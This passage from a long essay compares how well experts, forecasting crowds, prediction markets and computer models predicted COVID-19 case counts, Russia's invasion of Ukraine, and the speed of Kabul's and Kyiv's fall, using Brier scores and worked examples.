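Most of the gap on the numerical questions comes from one question, about daily cases in Georgia in May. The experts forecast 1,044, which was 58% too high, and the crowd forecast 702, which was 6.5% too high. But the experts' figure assumed that Georgia would loosen its restrictions. Assuming it would not, they forecast 487, which was 26% below the count Metaculus used. McAndrew and Reich judged the second assumption closer to what the state did. Without the Georgia question, the average error is 14.9% for the experts and 12.8% for the crowd, and the experts were closer on two of the three remaining questions.

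The crowd's lead on the questions with fixed ranges is more convincing, though it may come partly from how the experts' forecasts were pooled. Averaging the probabilities of experts who disagree spreads the forecast over many answers, which worsens its score when the true answer is fairly clear, as it was by May for case counts a week ahead.

Few studies compare crowd and expert forecasts pooled in the same way. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found only one study, unpublished, that pooled both, and the crowd did about 3% better. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), from the policy institute IFP, describes a project with the same margin across 217 questions on infectious disease, in which experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. It also reports that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters beat the intelligence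 agencies' market by about 30%, but with the benefit of a better pooling method. In a like-for-like comparison, their lead was 10% and not statistically significant.

### Crowds against computer models

By autumn 2020, public "forecast hubs" were collecting predictions from many research teams every week and combining them into an ensemble, usually by taking a mean or median. Ensembles are a demanding benchmark because they tend to beat their individual members. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared a human crowd's forecasts with those of an ensemble for 21 weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021.

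They used the weighted interval score, which judges a whole set of ranges at once. For a single range from *l* to *u* that should hold the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Suppose the outcome is 1,150 cases. A 90% range of 900 to 1,100 scores 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,200, and a range of 700 to 1,300 scores only 600. A narrow range pays off only when it is right.

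Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score (lower is better) was 11% lower than the ensemble's on cases and 26% higher on deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can take in news that is hard to put into a model, such as the partial lockdown Germany announced for November 2020. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, and a computer is better at that calculation. The crowd was badly overconfident on cases. Its 90% ranges contained the true count 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead.

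Part of this overconfidence may come from how the forecasts were pooled. Bosse and colleagues averaged the ends of people's ranges, whereas McAndrew and Reich averaged probabilities. For the ten experts above, averaging the ends gives a range of 1,010 to 1,390, far below a count of 2,500.

The crowd was small, with a median of six people behind each forecast. Most of them were recruited from a centre for disease modelling in London, and the only two who took part every week helped write the study. The ensemble was also small, with about five models on average.

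Two later contests drew more people.

| Contest | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, October 2020 to March 2021 | Crowd's score 11% lower (better) | Crowd's score 26% higher (worse) |
| United States, January to June 2021 | Average error 33.5% for the crowd, 32.8% for the models | Average error 7% for the crowd, 10% for the models |
| United Kingdom, May to August 2021 | Crowd's score 5% higher, or 9% lower on a log scale | Crowd's score 6% higher, or 3% lower on a log scale |

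*Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) pooled forecasts of US cases and deaths from 404 people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and compared them with the US Forecast Hub, an ensemble of up to 48 models. The crowd's median was closer to the truth on three of six forecasts of cases and four of six forecasts of deaths. If the crowd and the ensemble were equally likely to be closer each time, the crowd would win four or more out of six about a third of the time.

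McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, rescored the same surveys using full ranges instead of medians and excluding human forecasts made after the models' deadline. On this scoring, the crowd did about as well as the models on cases but clearly worse in two of the six surveys on deaths, where its medians had looked better. Adding the crowd's forecasts to the models' improved accuracy on cases and made little difference on deaths. The crowd therefore seems to have contributed something the models lacked, even though it was no more accurate on average.

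Whether the crowd or the models did better in Britain depends on how errors are measured. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts from 90 people over 13 weeks, with a median of 17 taking part in any week. The ordinary score measures errors in numbers of cases, so a few forecasts around the July peak dominate it, and the crowd overshot that peak by more than the models did. A log scale treats a forecast of double the true number as equally bad whether the truth is 1,000 or 100,000, and the crowd did better on that scale. Errors in absolute numbers probably matter more to a hospital short of beds, because its needs depend on how many patients arrive. The benchmark was also not fully independent of the crowd, because it was the European hub's ensemble, which included the crowd's forecast.

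These contests compare practised or interested people with models, which the people were free to look at before answering. They show that a crowd can match a good ensemble over a few weeks, but not how well the crowd would have done without any models.

### Good Judgment's nine reopening questions

Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews the record of the company's superforecasters on nine questions about the return to normal life, such as when Disney World would reopen and whether the Tokyo Olympics would go ahead in 2021. Averaged over the life of each question, their Brier scores were below 0.1 on six of the nine, on the scale from 0 to 2. They did best on the reopening of New York's schools and the return of American baseball or football, scoring 0.007 on each.

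The superforecasters' worst score, 0.298, was on the question of when Germany's top football league would next admit spectators. They favoured the right answer from early July, but moved away from it in mid-August, when Angela Merkel and the health ministers ruled out spectators for the time being. The change was reasonable, but it made their score worse because clubs admitted limited numbers of fans in September.

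The superforecasters' scores are good, but the review doesn't compare them with a scored benchmark. It compares the forecasts with remarks in the press, including an analyst's prediction that Disney World might stay shut until 2021. Such remarks don't include probabilities, and the company could choose which to quote. Even a crude rule, such as always believing the official announcement, would have been a more informative benchmark. That rule would have been right about the Olympics and wrong about German football, and it would be useful to know how it did on the other seven questions.

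Good Judgment's professionals had forecast on more than 40 COVID-19 questions that resolved between March 2020 and August 2021. The company published its review of nine of them in March 2022, when it knew all the outcomes. It chose the nine by theme, which is more defensible than picking the best scores one at a time, but the theme excluded case and death counts, and therefore the 3% forecast. The review is evidence that the superforecasters were good at judging when institutions would reopen, though it doesn't give their average accuracy on COVID-19 questions.

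### Whether skill had to wait for data

The American panel's weekly forecasts improved after mid-March, as testing expanded and data accumulated. But McAndrew and Reich had begun sending the experts feedback on 9 March, the epidemic's explosive growth slowed in April, and from 13 April the surveys asked for probabilities instead of the smallest, most likely and largest numbers. Any of these changes could have helped, so the improvement can't be attributed to testing and data alone.

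Comparing different questions at the same date avoids some of this problem. In the American surveys of 2021, the crowd's average error was 7% for deaths, which it could anticipate from cases and hospital admissions, and 57% for the share of infections caused by variants that could evade immunity, for which it had little evidence. The true share was sometimes small, which inflates percentage errors, but the gap is still large. An earlier contest that Bosse and colleagues describe showed a similar pattern. Human forecasters beat computer models on two American flu seasons, for which they could study past seasons, but did slightly worse than the models on chikungunya, which was new to the Americas.

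Accurate numerical forecasts probably depended on data, but forecasters could give useful probabilities before they had much of it. The panel gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths when its weekly case forecasts were still poor. An official could act on that probability without an accurate forecast of the next week's cases. Even with plentiful data, forecasters kept their worst habit, which was to expect the current trend to continue. In November 2020, after eight months of daily figures, neither the crowd nor the models predicted that cases in Germany were about to stop rising.

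## Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine: matching the questions

In the COVID-19 contests, experts, crowds and models mostly forecast the same quantities, so one could score them against each other. Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine are harder to compare. On 14 February 2022, ten days before the attack, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that the chance of an invasion was about 60% on one site and 22% on another. The two sites' questions defined an invasion differently and had different deadlines.

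Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 and then backed separatists in the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine, so its forces were already in parts of the country. In late 2021 it massed troops along the border. On 3 December the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had found plans for an attack with up to 175,000 troops. Three forecasting platforms opened questions within four weeks.

### One invasion, several questions

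Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) had the most forecasters of the three, with 1,157. INFER's version, now archived as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), had 174. On Good Judgment Open, 377 people answered *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO…* (2021), a question from the user Nick-Nolan about whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading.

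Prediction markets contributed little to forecasts of the invasion, because PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi had no contract on it. Manifold, where anyone can open a play-money market, had several dozen traders on its invasion market. Insight Prediction, a new site, claimed to have $93,000 of real money invested.

The 14 February snapshot gives only a combined range for the main platforms, about 48% to 60%. It relies on a chart by the forecaster Clay Graubard, who compared Metaculus, INFER and Good Judgment's superforecasters.

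| Forecast | What had to happen | Deadline | 14 February | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Russia invades further Ukrainian territory | End of 2022 | 48–60% | 89% on 22 February |
| INFER | At least 50,000 Russian troops openly enter Ukraine; the separatist Donbas counts, Crimea does not | End of 2022 | 48–60% | 89% at the close |
| Good Judgment Open | NATO or a member accuses Russia of sending in ground forces; Crimea does not count | 31 May 2022 | – | 100% at the close |
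| Superforecasters | – | – | 48–60% | – |
| Manifold (play money) | Whatever the market's creator accepts | – | 36% | About 50% on the eve |
| Insight Prediction (real money) | – | – | 22% | – |

The last column can't be used to rank the platforms. Good Judgment Open accepted forecasts until 05:00 GMT on 24 February, about two hours after the attack began, so its 100% doesn't show that forecasters anticipated the invasion. INFER resolved its question on 28 February, so its 89% may also date from after troops had crossed the border. Only the Metaculus and Manifold figures certainly date from before the invasion.

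One person with fixed beliefs could have given very different answers to these questions on 14 February. Suppose Hana gives 30% to a full-scale invasion by the end of May and another 5% to one later in the year. She gives 15% to a small Russian force openly entering the separatist Donbas that spring, 10% to air or artillery strikes with no troops crossing, and 40% to none of these. On INFER she should say 35%. On Good Judgment Open she should give 45% to an accusation of some kind. Asked whether Russia will use any new force against Ukraine this year, she should say 60%.

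In this example the definition matters much more than the deadline, which accounts for only 5 points. The same may have been true of the real forecasts. After the invasion, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Russia could not keep so many troops at the border indefinitely. If an attack was going to come in 2022, it was likely to come soon, so a question that ran to May was nearly the same as one that ran to December. Anyone who thought Russia might send its troops home and bring them back in the autumn would see a bigger difference between the two deadlines.

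Wording probably doesn't explain the two lowest numbers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought Manifold's price was wrong and spent some of his play money pushing it up, but it soon fell back. He couldn't explain the 22% on Insight Prediction, and he was too suspicious of the new site to bet there.

Good Judgment Open's question offered four answers: an invasion of the Donbas only, of other territory only, of both (the correct answer), or no invasion. The most accurate participant's average Brier score was 1.118 below the median participant's, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, so the median participant averaged at least 1.118 over the same days. An even spread over the four answers scores 0.75. The median participant's high score doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd expected peace. Someone who gave 55% to the Donbas only, 35% to no invasion and 10% to both would have thought an invasion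 likely and still scored 1.235.

### Did the Metaculus crowd see it coming?

After the invasion, Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) described a steady rise in the crowd's forecast, from 35% on 12 December to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February. Astral Codex Ten has the same forecast at 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February. The two sets of figures can both be right, because the Metaculus paper gives none between 18 January and 12 February. The forecast passed 50% in mid-January, fell back, and was still at about 45% on 11 February. That day the US government made its warnings more urgent, and by the next day the forecast was at 65%.

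The dip was a reasonable response to the news. Graubard told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he too lowered his forecast in January, while American and Russian diplomats were holding substantive talks about European security. The forum post *Predicting a global catastrophe* credits the Metaculus crowd with a successful prediction because its forecast was above 50% a month before the invasion. But the dip weakens that claim, because the forecast was below 50% two weeks before the invasion.

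Around 18 February the crowd's median was 79%, but the weighted "Metaculus Prediction" was 65%. Extremizing alone would have pushed 79% higher, so the weighting must have pulled it down, which means people with better records were generally less convinced than the rest. They may have been more sceptical or slower to update. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues' forecasts sometimes lag because they have jobs and children. The plain median was the better forecast that day, with a Brier score of 0.04 compared with 0.12, but a single question is weak evidence of whether weighting by past accuracy usually helps.

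To score the crowd over the whole period, one can take the five listed figures and assume that each held until the next.

| From | Days held | Forecast | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 37 | 35% | 0.423 |
| 18 January | 25 | 52% | 0.230 |
| 12 February | 7 | 65% | 0.123 |
| 19 February | 3 | 75% | 0.063 |
| 22 February | 2 | 89% | 0.012 |

The average over the 74 days is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. Holding each figure flat is a little harsh, because the crowd was climbing for much of the time. Drawing straight lines between all the known points, including the dip, gives about 0.26. Metaculus' own scoring agrees. For a yes-or-no question its Baseline score is

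100 × (1 + log₂ p)

averaged over time, where *p* is the probability given to what happened, so a constant 50% scores zero. The crowd's score was −6.1, equivalent to saying 48% throughout.

The crowd did have some skill. A forecast of 50% did well here only because the war happened, and someone who gave 50% to every feared invasion would have a very poor record. A person who ignored the crisis and went by how rarely one country launches a large attack on another might have said 5%, which scores 0.90. Against that benchmark, the crowd's skill is about 66%. Its score also reflects that, for most of the winter, its forecasts stayed close enough to 50% to look mediocre whether or not Russia invaded. If Russia had called off the attack on 24 February, the same forecasts would have averaged 0.24 over the same days.

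### The 8% for Kyiv

Critics of the platform also often say that on 11 February its crowd gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would be in Kyiv in 2022. They are referring to Metaculus' question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, which drew 760 forecasters. The 8% figure is plausible given the other forecasts from that date.

The crowd put the chance of an invasion at about 45% and the chance of troops in Kyiv at 8%, which implies that it expected roughly one invasion in six to reach the capital. Most of its 45% was therefore on a smaller war, probably in the east and south. The 8% still looks low, because three days later forecasters put the chance of Russia *taking* Kyiv, if it invaded, at about 30%. An army can enter a city without taking it, so the chance of troops entering Kyiv should have been at least that high. However, different people may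 have answered the two questions, and the American warning came between the two forecasts.

The 8% forecast can never be scored, because Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. Russian forces reached the edge of the city within days, and the crowd's forecast rose sharply to 97%. It was still at 92% in March, when a market on Insight Prediction was at 52% on almost the same question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) found only one difference, that the market required two media reports and Metaculus one. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast was 25%.

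The 8% forecast was more relevant than the 45% forecast to a family in Kyiv deciding whether to leave. Investors also seem to have expected a smaller invasion or none. Russian share prices fell by about a third on 24 February, which is hard to explain if investors had already priced in a full-scale war and the sanctions that followed.

### Scholars, analysts and commentators

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) surveys international relations scholars at American universities. Between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, it asked whether, in the next year, Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know, according to *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022). The project asked its other respondents a similar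 question about China and Taiwan. China did not attack, and only 11% had said yes, so the scholars weren't simply predicting war wherever they were asked about it.

The 56% is the share of scholars who said yes, so it can't be compared directly with a probability. If every scholar had put the chance at 55%, all of them could have said yes. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022) report in *Poll: Will Russia Invade Ukraine?* that 62% of specialists in international security said yes, compared with 51% of other scholars. Expertise in Russia or Eastern Europe made almost no difference, and answers hardly changed as the crisis developed.

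The American public gave a similar answer. In late January, 62% of adults told the pollster YouGov that Russia was very or fairly likely to invade Ukraine within two years, according to its *Daily Survey* (2022). That was twice the period the scholars were asked about. A quarter of them also thought an invasion of Latvia likely, so their answers partly reflected general alarm about Russia.

The economist Tyler Cowen searched for people who had predicted the war and found hardly any scholars of international relations among them (*How did the IR community get Russia/Ukraine so wrong?*, 2022). A reader sent him the TRIP survey. Cowen replied that a "yes" could have meant some minor additional action, which many people were predicting at the time, and that the survey should have asked about a full-scale invasion (*Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, Marginal Revolution, 2022).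 His objection is fair, because Hana would have said yes to TRIP's question while giving a full-scale invasion only a 35% chance.

Analysts who published forecasts were more sceptical than the survey respondents. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed forecasts, mostly in English, from late 2021 until the attack. In the great majority, the forecasters considered an all-out invasion improbable, usually because it would do Russia too much harm. The Institute for the Study of War, for example, set out the risks Putin would face and judged him "very unlikely" to invade. This is consistent with the TRIP result, because a scholar could expect some use of force and still think an all-out invasion improbable. Driedger and Polianskii give no tally, however, and one can't score most of the forecasts because they used words such as "unlikely",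 which might mean 10% or 40%.

The analysts correctly expected that an invasion would bring Russia fierce resistance, heavy sanctions and isolation, and the Russian government had plenty of information to expect the same. In Driedger and Polianskii's account, the analysts wrongly assumed that Russia's leaders would weigh these consequences as an outsider would. The leaders had become more willing to take risks with each military operation since the mid-2000s, and officials increasingly told them what they wanted to hear. There was little evidence of either change before the invasion, which Driedger and Polianskii say they too had thought unlikely.

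De Neufville made the same mistake. When asked in January whether Russia would invade, he answered that invading didn't make sense, "so probably not". He calls this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see things as you do. He also defends it as a starting point, since forecasting would be very hard if people might do anything at any time.

Analysts who argued that Russia had too much to lose by invading could still have given a useful probability if they had allowed for being wrong about Putin. Suppose an analyst is 75% sure that Putin weighs the losses as she does. She puts the chance of an invasion at 5% if he does and 70% if he doesn't. Her overall forecast should be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 70%, or about 21%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that she has misjudged him.

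Michaels (2024) gives a much more favourable account of German experts in *Caught off guard?*. She examined what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, and found that they steadily produced timely, accurate and convincing warnings. Her standard differs from Driedger and Polianskii's because a warning requires only a claim about future harm. An expert who wrote that a large attack was unlikely but that Berlin should prepare for one might count as a success in her study and a failure in theirs. Both assessments could be right, since the expert gave good advice but forecast poorly.

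Scott Alexander collected commentators' predictions on Astral Codex Ten, and a few included probabilities that can be compared directly. On 2 February, when the Metaculus crowd was at 49% (a Brier score of 0.26), the political writer Richard Hanania said 65% (0.12). The journalist Matthew Yglesias had said 40% in January (0.36), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said 30% in February (0.49). The military strategist Edward Luttwak gave no number but insisted that Russia would not invade because "Putin is not a fool", implying that an invasion would do Russia more harm than good. Alexander also praised Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive, after several readers named him as having consistently predicted the invasion. Asking who got it right is a good way to find people worth reading, but some of the people it identifies will have been lucky.

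### Believing the American warning

From early December the US government published an unusual amount of its intelligence. Forecasters could have done well by believing it. Someone who forecast 90% every day from 12 February, the day after the sharper warning, would have scored 0.01 a day until the invasion. The Metaculus crowd averaged about 0.09 over the same twelve days.

At the time, it was much less obvious that the rule was a good one. Many people remembered the 2003 claims about Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and the government was not showing its evidence. Alexander ignored the February warning because he couldn't work out what was behind it. An interviewee in Berlin gave Michaels much the same reason for discounting American and British intelligence. Hanania, usually a critic of American foreign policy, was proud to have concluded that the intelligence was probably right. Ukraine's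 president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had more at stake than any of them, and according to Astral Codex Ten he was saying until almost the day of the invasion that everything would be okay.

Some forecasters had evidence beyond Washington's statements. Satellite images showed the build-up, and there were reports that Russia was moving blood supplies to the border and changing its rules on conscripts. Graubard says he was at 62% around 1 January and 88% at the start of February, before the sharpest warning. He credits a theory of what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it, which helped him decide which talks to watch. If he stayed near 62% through January, his average Brier score from New Year to the invasion was about 0.09, compared with 0.26 for the crowd's listed figures over the same days. By the end, he was working on the question for up to nine hours a day. He reached 99% three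 or four days before the attack, which de Neufville thought left too little room for things nobody had considered.

Even Graubard's 62% came four weeks after the Washington Post's report. The platforms' questions also came after it, and INFER's question cites the intelligence in its first line. This record therefore tests whether people could weigh a public warning from a source they only partly trusted. Many experts lacked that valuable skill, but it differs from foreseeing a war that no government has warned of. Whether the invasion was a surprise depends on the date and the wording of the question. By mid-February, an attack of some kind would not have surprised the Metaculus crowd, though on the 11th Russian troops in Kyiv still would have. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and says that the attack was foreseen and only its immediate outcome was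 astonishing.

An earlier TRIP poll comes closer to testing scholars' forecasts without a warning. Between 24 and 27 February 2014, the project asked 905 scholars whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. Only 14% said yes, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*, and by 28 February Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea. Eight years later, 56% expected Russia to use force. By then scholars had seen in Crimea what Russia was willing to do, so the published intelligence can't explain all of the increase.

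## How fast governments fall: Kabul, Kyiv and Damascus

Kabul, Kyiv and Damascus all came under attack between 2021 and 2024, and each time forecasters misjudged the speed of events, though not always in the same direction. A forecaster can correctly expect a government to fall and still be wrong about the date by a year, and the date may matter most to an embassy planning an evacuation.

### Kabul: estimates in months, a fall in days

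In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that the last US troops would leave Afghanistan. American officials at first thought the Afghan government could hold out for two years after that, according to The New Arab's *Afghan government may collapse 'in six months' if US troops withdraw*. The table lists later estimates. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

| Date in 2021 | Who | Estimate | Date implied |
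|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | CIA | Government falls by the end of the year | By 31 December 2021 |
| By mid-June | A later US assessment | Taliban in full control within two years | By mid-2023 |
| Mid-June | US intelligence agencies jointly | Collapse possible 6 to 12 months after the withdrawal | March to September 2022 |
| 8 July | Canadian military | Six months at most | By early January 2022 |
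| 11 August | US intelligence | Kabul cut off in 30 days and possibly taken in 90 | By 9 November 2021 |

The first two figures come from Daily Sabah's summary of a Wall Street Journal review of nearly two dozen assessments by four agencies. The Hill's *Intel analysis* gives the joint estimate and adds that some officials thought three months was possible. The Canadian figure comes from parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, and the last figure comes from Reuters' *Taliban could take over Kabul in 90 days* (2021).

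The CIA's May estimate and the Canadian one were correct, because both gave a latest date for Kabul's fall and the city fell before it. But they were poor guides for planning an evacuation, because "by the end of the year" could mean next week or late December. An official who hears "six months at most" may well plan for close to six months.

The joint June estimate has a different problem, because its six-month period started only when the withdrawal ended. Fox News, carrying the Journal's original report, gave 11 September as the deadline for the last troops to leave, which put the end of the six months in March 2022. The last troops left on 30 August, but the government had fallen two weeks earlier, before the six months began.

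General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, said afterwards that estimates had ranged from weeks to years and that nothing he saw pointed to a collapse in 11 days (Axios, 2021). He later told senators that most assessments expected a collapse in late autumn or early winter, with Kabul perhaps holding until spring, according to Task & Purpose's *America's top generals finally cut the bulls–t on Afghanistan*. But intelligence agencies had also warned that if the Taliban seized cities, a "cascading collapse" could follow rapidly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Intelligence Warned of Afghan Military Collapse* (2021). The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and the rapid collapse followed as the agencies had warned.

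Few people reacted quickly enough to the Taliban's advance. By 11 August 2021 the Taliban had taken eight provincial capitals in six days, yet US intelligence still estimated that Kabul might fall in 90 days. On 12 August, three days before Kabul fell, Charles Lister, a specialist on the region's jihadist groups, wrote in *A Taliban victory would be a major win* (2021) that even the worst-case estimate of 30 days looked optimistic.

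### From a median to a probability

An estimate such as "about nine months" can be turned into a probability for any shorter period, if one assumes that the chance of collapse is the same every day. Write *M* for the median, the time by which the government is as likely as not to have fallen. The chance that it falls within time *t* is then

P = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

The June 2021 estimate put the collapse of the Afghan government in March 2022 at the earliest, nine months away. Kabul fell about eight weeks after the estimate. If nine months (39 weeks) is taken as the median time to collapse and the risk is constant, the chance of collapse within eight weeks was 1 − 2^(−8/39), or about 13%.

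An event with a 13% chance isn't very surprising, so the early fall is only modest evidence against a nine-month median. A forecaster with a median of eight weeks would have given it a 50% chance, less than four times as high. The August estimate was closer in days but gave a lower probability to what happened. A median of 90 days implies a 3% chance of a fall within four days, and even a median of 30 days implies only 9%. However, "possibly in 90 days" may have meant a date earlier than the median.

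The weak point is the assumption of a constant daily chance, because Afghan soldiers reacted to what other soldiers did. Many had gone unpaid for months, and in June local politicians and tribal elders were already negotiating surrenders in exchange for safe passage. A soldier in that position has reason to fight if he expects the next garrison to fight, and to make a deal if he expects it to surrender.

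Suppose a government has ten garrisons. One will surrender whatever happens, another once it has seen one surrender, another once it has seen two, and so on. All ten fall, perhaps within days. If the garrison that was waiting for one surrender decides to wait for two, only the first falls and the government survives. No intelligence agency could reliably observe such a small difference in resolve. A forecaster should therefore put a fair amount of probability on both a very quick collapse and a long survival.

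The median alone doesn't show that possibility. A forecaster might give a 25% chance that the army is ready to dissolve, with a median time to collapse of three weeks, and a 75% chance that it will fight, with a median of 15 months. Her overall median would still be about nine months, but her chance of a collapse within eight weeks would be 27%, twice what the simple formula gives.

When an army's cohesion depends on expectations, its leaders' public statements are also poor evidence of what they believe. Trofimov reported in the Wall Street Journal that on 10 August the Afghan foreign minister spoke confidently of turning the tide and complained of a "panic mood among some actors". He may have believed what he said, but admitting that Kabul might fall within the week would have made its fall more likely.

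### What the forecasting platforms gave

In July 2021, the superforecasters gave Kabul a 6% chance of falling before September, according to an Astral Codex Ten post excerpted in Scene Wiki's *Kabul*. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.88. We Are Not Saved (2021), a podcast, concluded that they seemed to have made no forecast on Afghanistan. If they made the forecast in the middle of the month, and the chance of Kabul falling was the same each day, their median estimate of how long the city would hold was about 17 months. They therefore seem to have been more optimistic about the government than the joint intelligence estimate was.

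Two questions opened on Good Judgment Open, the public site, on 16 July: whether President Ashraf Ghani would flee or lose office before 1 January 2022, and whether the United States would fully evacuate or lose control of its embassy before 1 December. Both crowds closed at 100%, which again shows only that people had read the news. The leaderboards are more useful. The best forecaster in *Will Ashraf Ghani either flee Afghanistan or cease to be its president* (2021) beat the median participant by 0.862 on the scale from 0 to 2, so the median participant did no better than someone who said 34% throughout. In *Will the US fully evacuate or lose control of its embassy* (2021), the margin was 1.577, so the median participant did no better than someone who said 11% throughout.

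These figures cover only the days when the best forecaster was active, but they roughly match those of the superforecasters. A 34% chance spread evenly from mid-July to the end of the year comes to about 11% before September. The crowd's low forecast for the embassy may also reflect doubt that Washington would abandon the building completely, even with the Taliban close by.

The last median forecast on Metaculus's *When will the Taliban take Kabul?* was 16 August, one day late, with the middle half of the forecast running from 14 to 21 August. The crowd must have reached this forecast very near the end, because its Baseline score over the life of the question was only 6.2, where spreading probability evenly across the dates scores zero. A few weeks of such a narrow and accurate forecast would probably have earned far more. The question drew 77 forecasters. More than twice as many answered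 *Will the Taliban capture the Presidential Palace in Kabul by 2026-09-11?* (2021), which covered the next five years. A forecaster could have answered 90% to that question in July and still expected Ghani to be in power at the end of the year.

### Kyiv: a fall that did not come

On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's invasion, the Metaculus crowd put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. Polymarket traders were betting on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would still be Ukraine's president on 22 April. Kyiv never fell, and he stayed in office. The forecasts below are from three posts on Astral Codex Ten, including *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). The third column shows what the 28 February forecast would have become if the daily chance of Kyiv falling had stayed constant and the only news had been that the city still held.

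| Date in 2022 | Kyiv falls by 1 April | From passing time alone | Zelenskyy still president on 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Up to 90% | – | As low as 12% |
| 28 February | 69% | 69% | 42% |
| 14 March | 14% | 48% | 80% |
| 21 March | 2% | 33% | 85% |

By the formula used for Kabul, the crowd's first-day forecast of a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall within 36 days implies a median of about 11 days. The US government reportedly expected the city to fall within four days, so the crowd was more cautious than the official estimate but still far too confident. Its forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, almost as bad as the score for the superforecasters' 6% forecast on Kabul.

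Manifold's play-money traders did better than Metaculus on 28 February, giving a 54% chance that Kyiv would fall. The two questions were similar, but Metaculus counted the city as fallen if Russia held six of its ten districts, while the Manifold market's creator was to decide informally. It's unclear how much of the gap between the forecasts this difference explains.

Scott Alexander noticed that the Metaculus forecast had fallen almost every day. Such a steady decline looks suspicious, because someone who expects to lower her forecast tomorrow should lower it today. The crowd forecast may have lagged because it still included old answers from people who hadn't returned to update them, but Polymarket's price, which reflects current trading, drifted in the same way. Another possible explanation was that forecasters were too slow to accept that Russia was weaker than they had thought.

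A reader of his blog pointed out that some drift is to be expected even in a good forecast. If the question is whether an atom will decay by 1 April, the right forecast falls a little every day that it doesn't, and jumps to 100% if it does. The small daily falls balance the possible jump, so the expected change is zero. But by the table's calculation, the passage of time explains only a fall from 69% to 48% by 14 March. The remaining 34 points of the fall must have come from news about the war or from forecasters catching up with older news.

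Forecasters seem to have been slower to revise their forecasts for the rest of Ukraine. Metaculus also asked whether at least three of six big cities, including Kyiv, would fall by 1 June. Between 28 February and 14 March, that forecast went from 71% to 70%, while the forecast for Kyiv alone dropped by 55 points. The later deadline and Russia's better progress in the south justify some of the difference. Russia took two of the six cities, Kherson and Mariupol.

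The crowd probably made this error because it relied on specialists, so its forecasts about Kyiv weren't independent of expert opinion. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he had thought Russia's army was a little overrated and that Ukraine would hold out longer than some people expected. But the experts he was reading mostly agreed that Russia would do well, and he didn't know enough to challenge them.

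### The CSIS study of the military analysts

For their CSIS study of the war, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien collected 181 pieces of analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. They found remarkable agreement that Russia would win quickly. In January 2022, for example, The Economist suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

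The analysts started from counts of soldiers and equipment. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But as the historian Hew Strachan points out in his foreword, Russia had about 175,000 troops on the border for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Analysts also paid little attention to what Ukraine's army had learned in eight years of fighting in the Donbas. British officers who had trained Ukrainian units wrote reports, but these went into a separate file and never reached the people assessing the military balance. Some of the dissenters Cohen and O'Brien found were retired officers who had taken part in such training.

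The political scientist Peter Rutland wrote in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) that much of the published analysis came from only ten to twenty experts. Newspapers kept returning to the same people, who read one another and relied on the same counts of tanks, so the 181 pieces are closer to one shared mistake than to 181 separate ones. The study doesn't score probabilities, and most of the analysts gave none.

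Specialists have offered several defences. War on the Rocks describes a podcast in which the Russia experts Michael Kofman and Dara Massicot and the historian Gian Gentile discussed how hard it is to predict combat performance. They also discussed how Russian officers had falsified reports, and how the invasion plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military, argues that nobody should expect experts to forecast accurately in the fog of war. Rutland adds that Cohen and O'Brien aren't Russia specialists, and that critics accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine.

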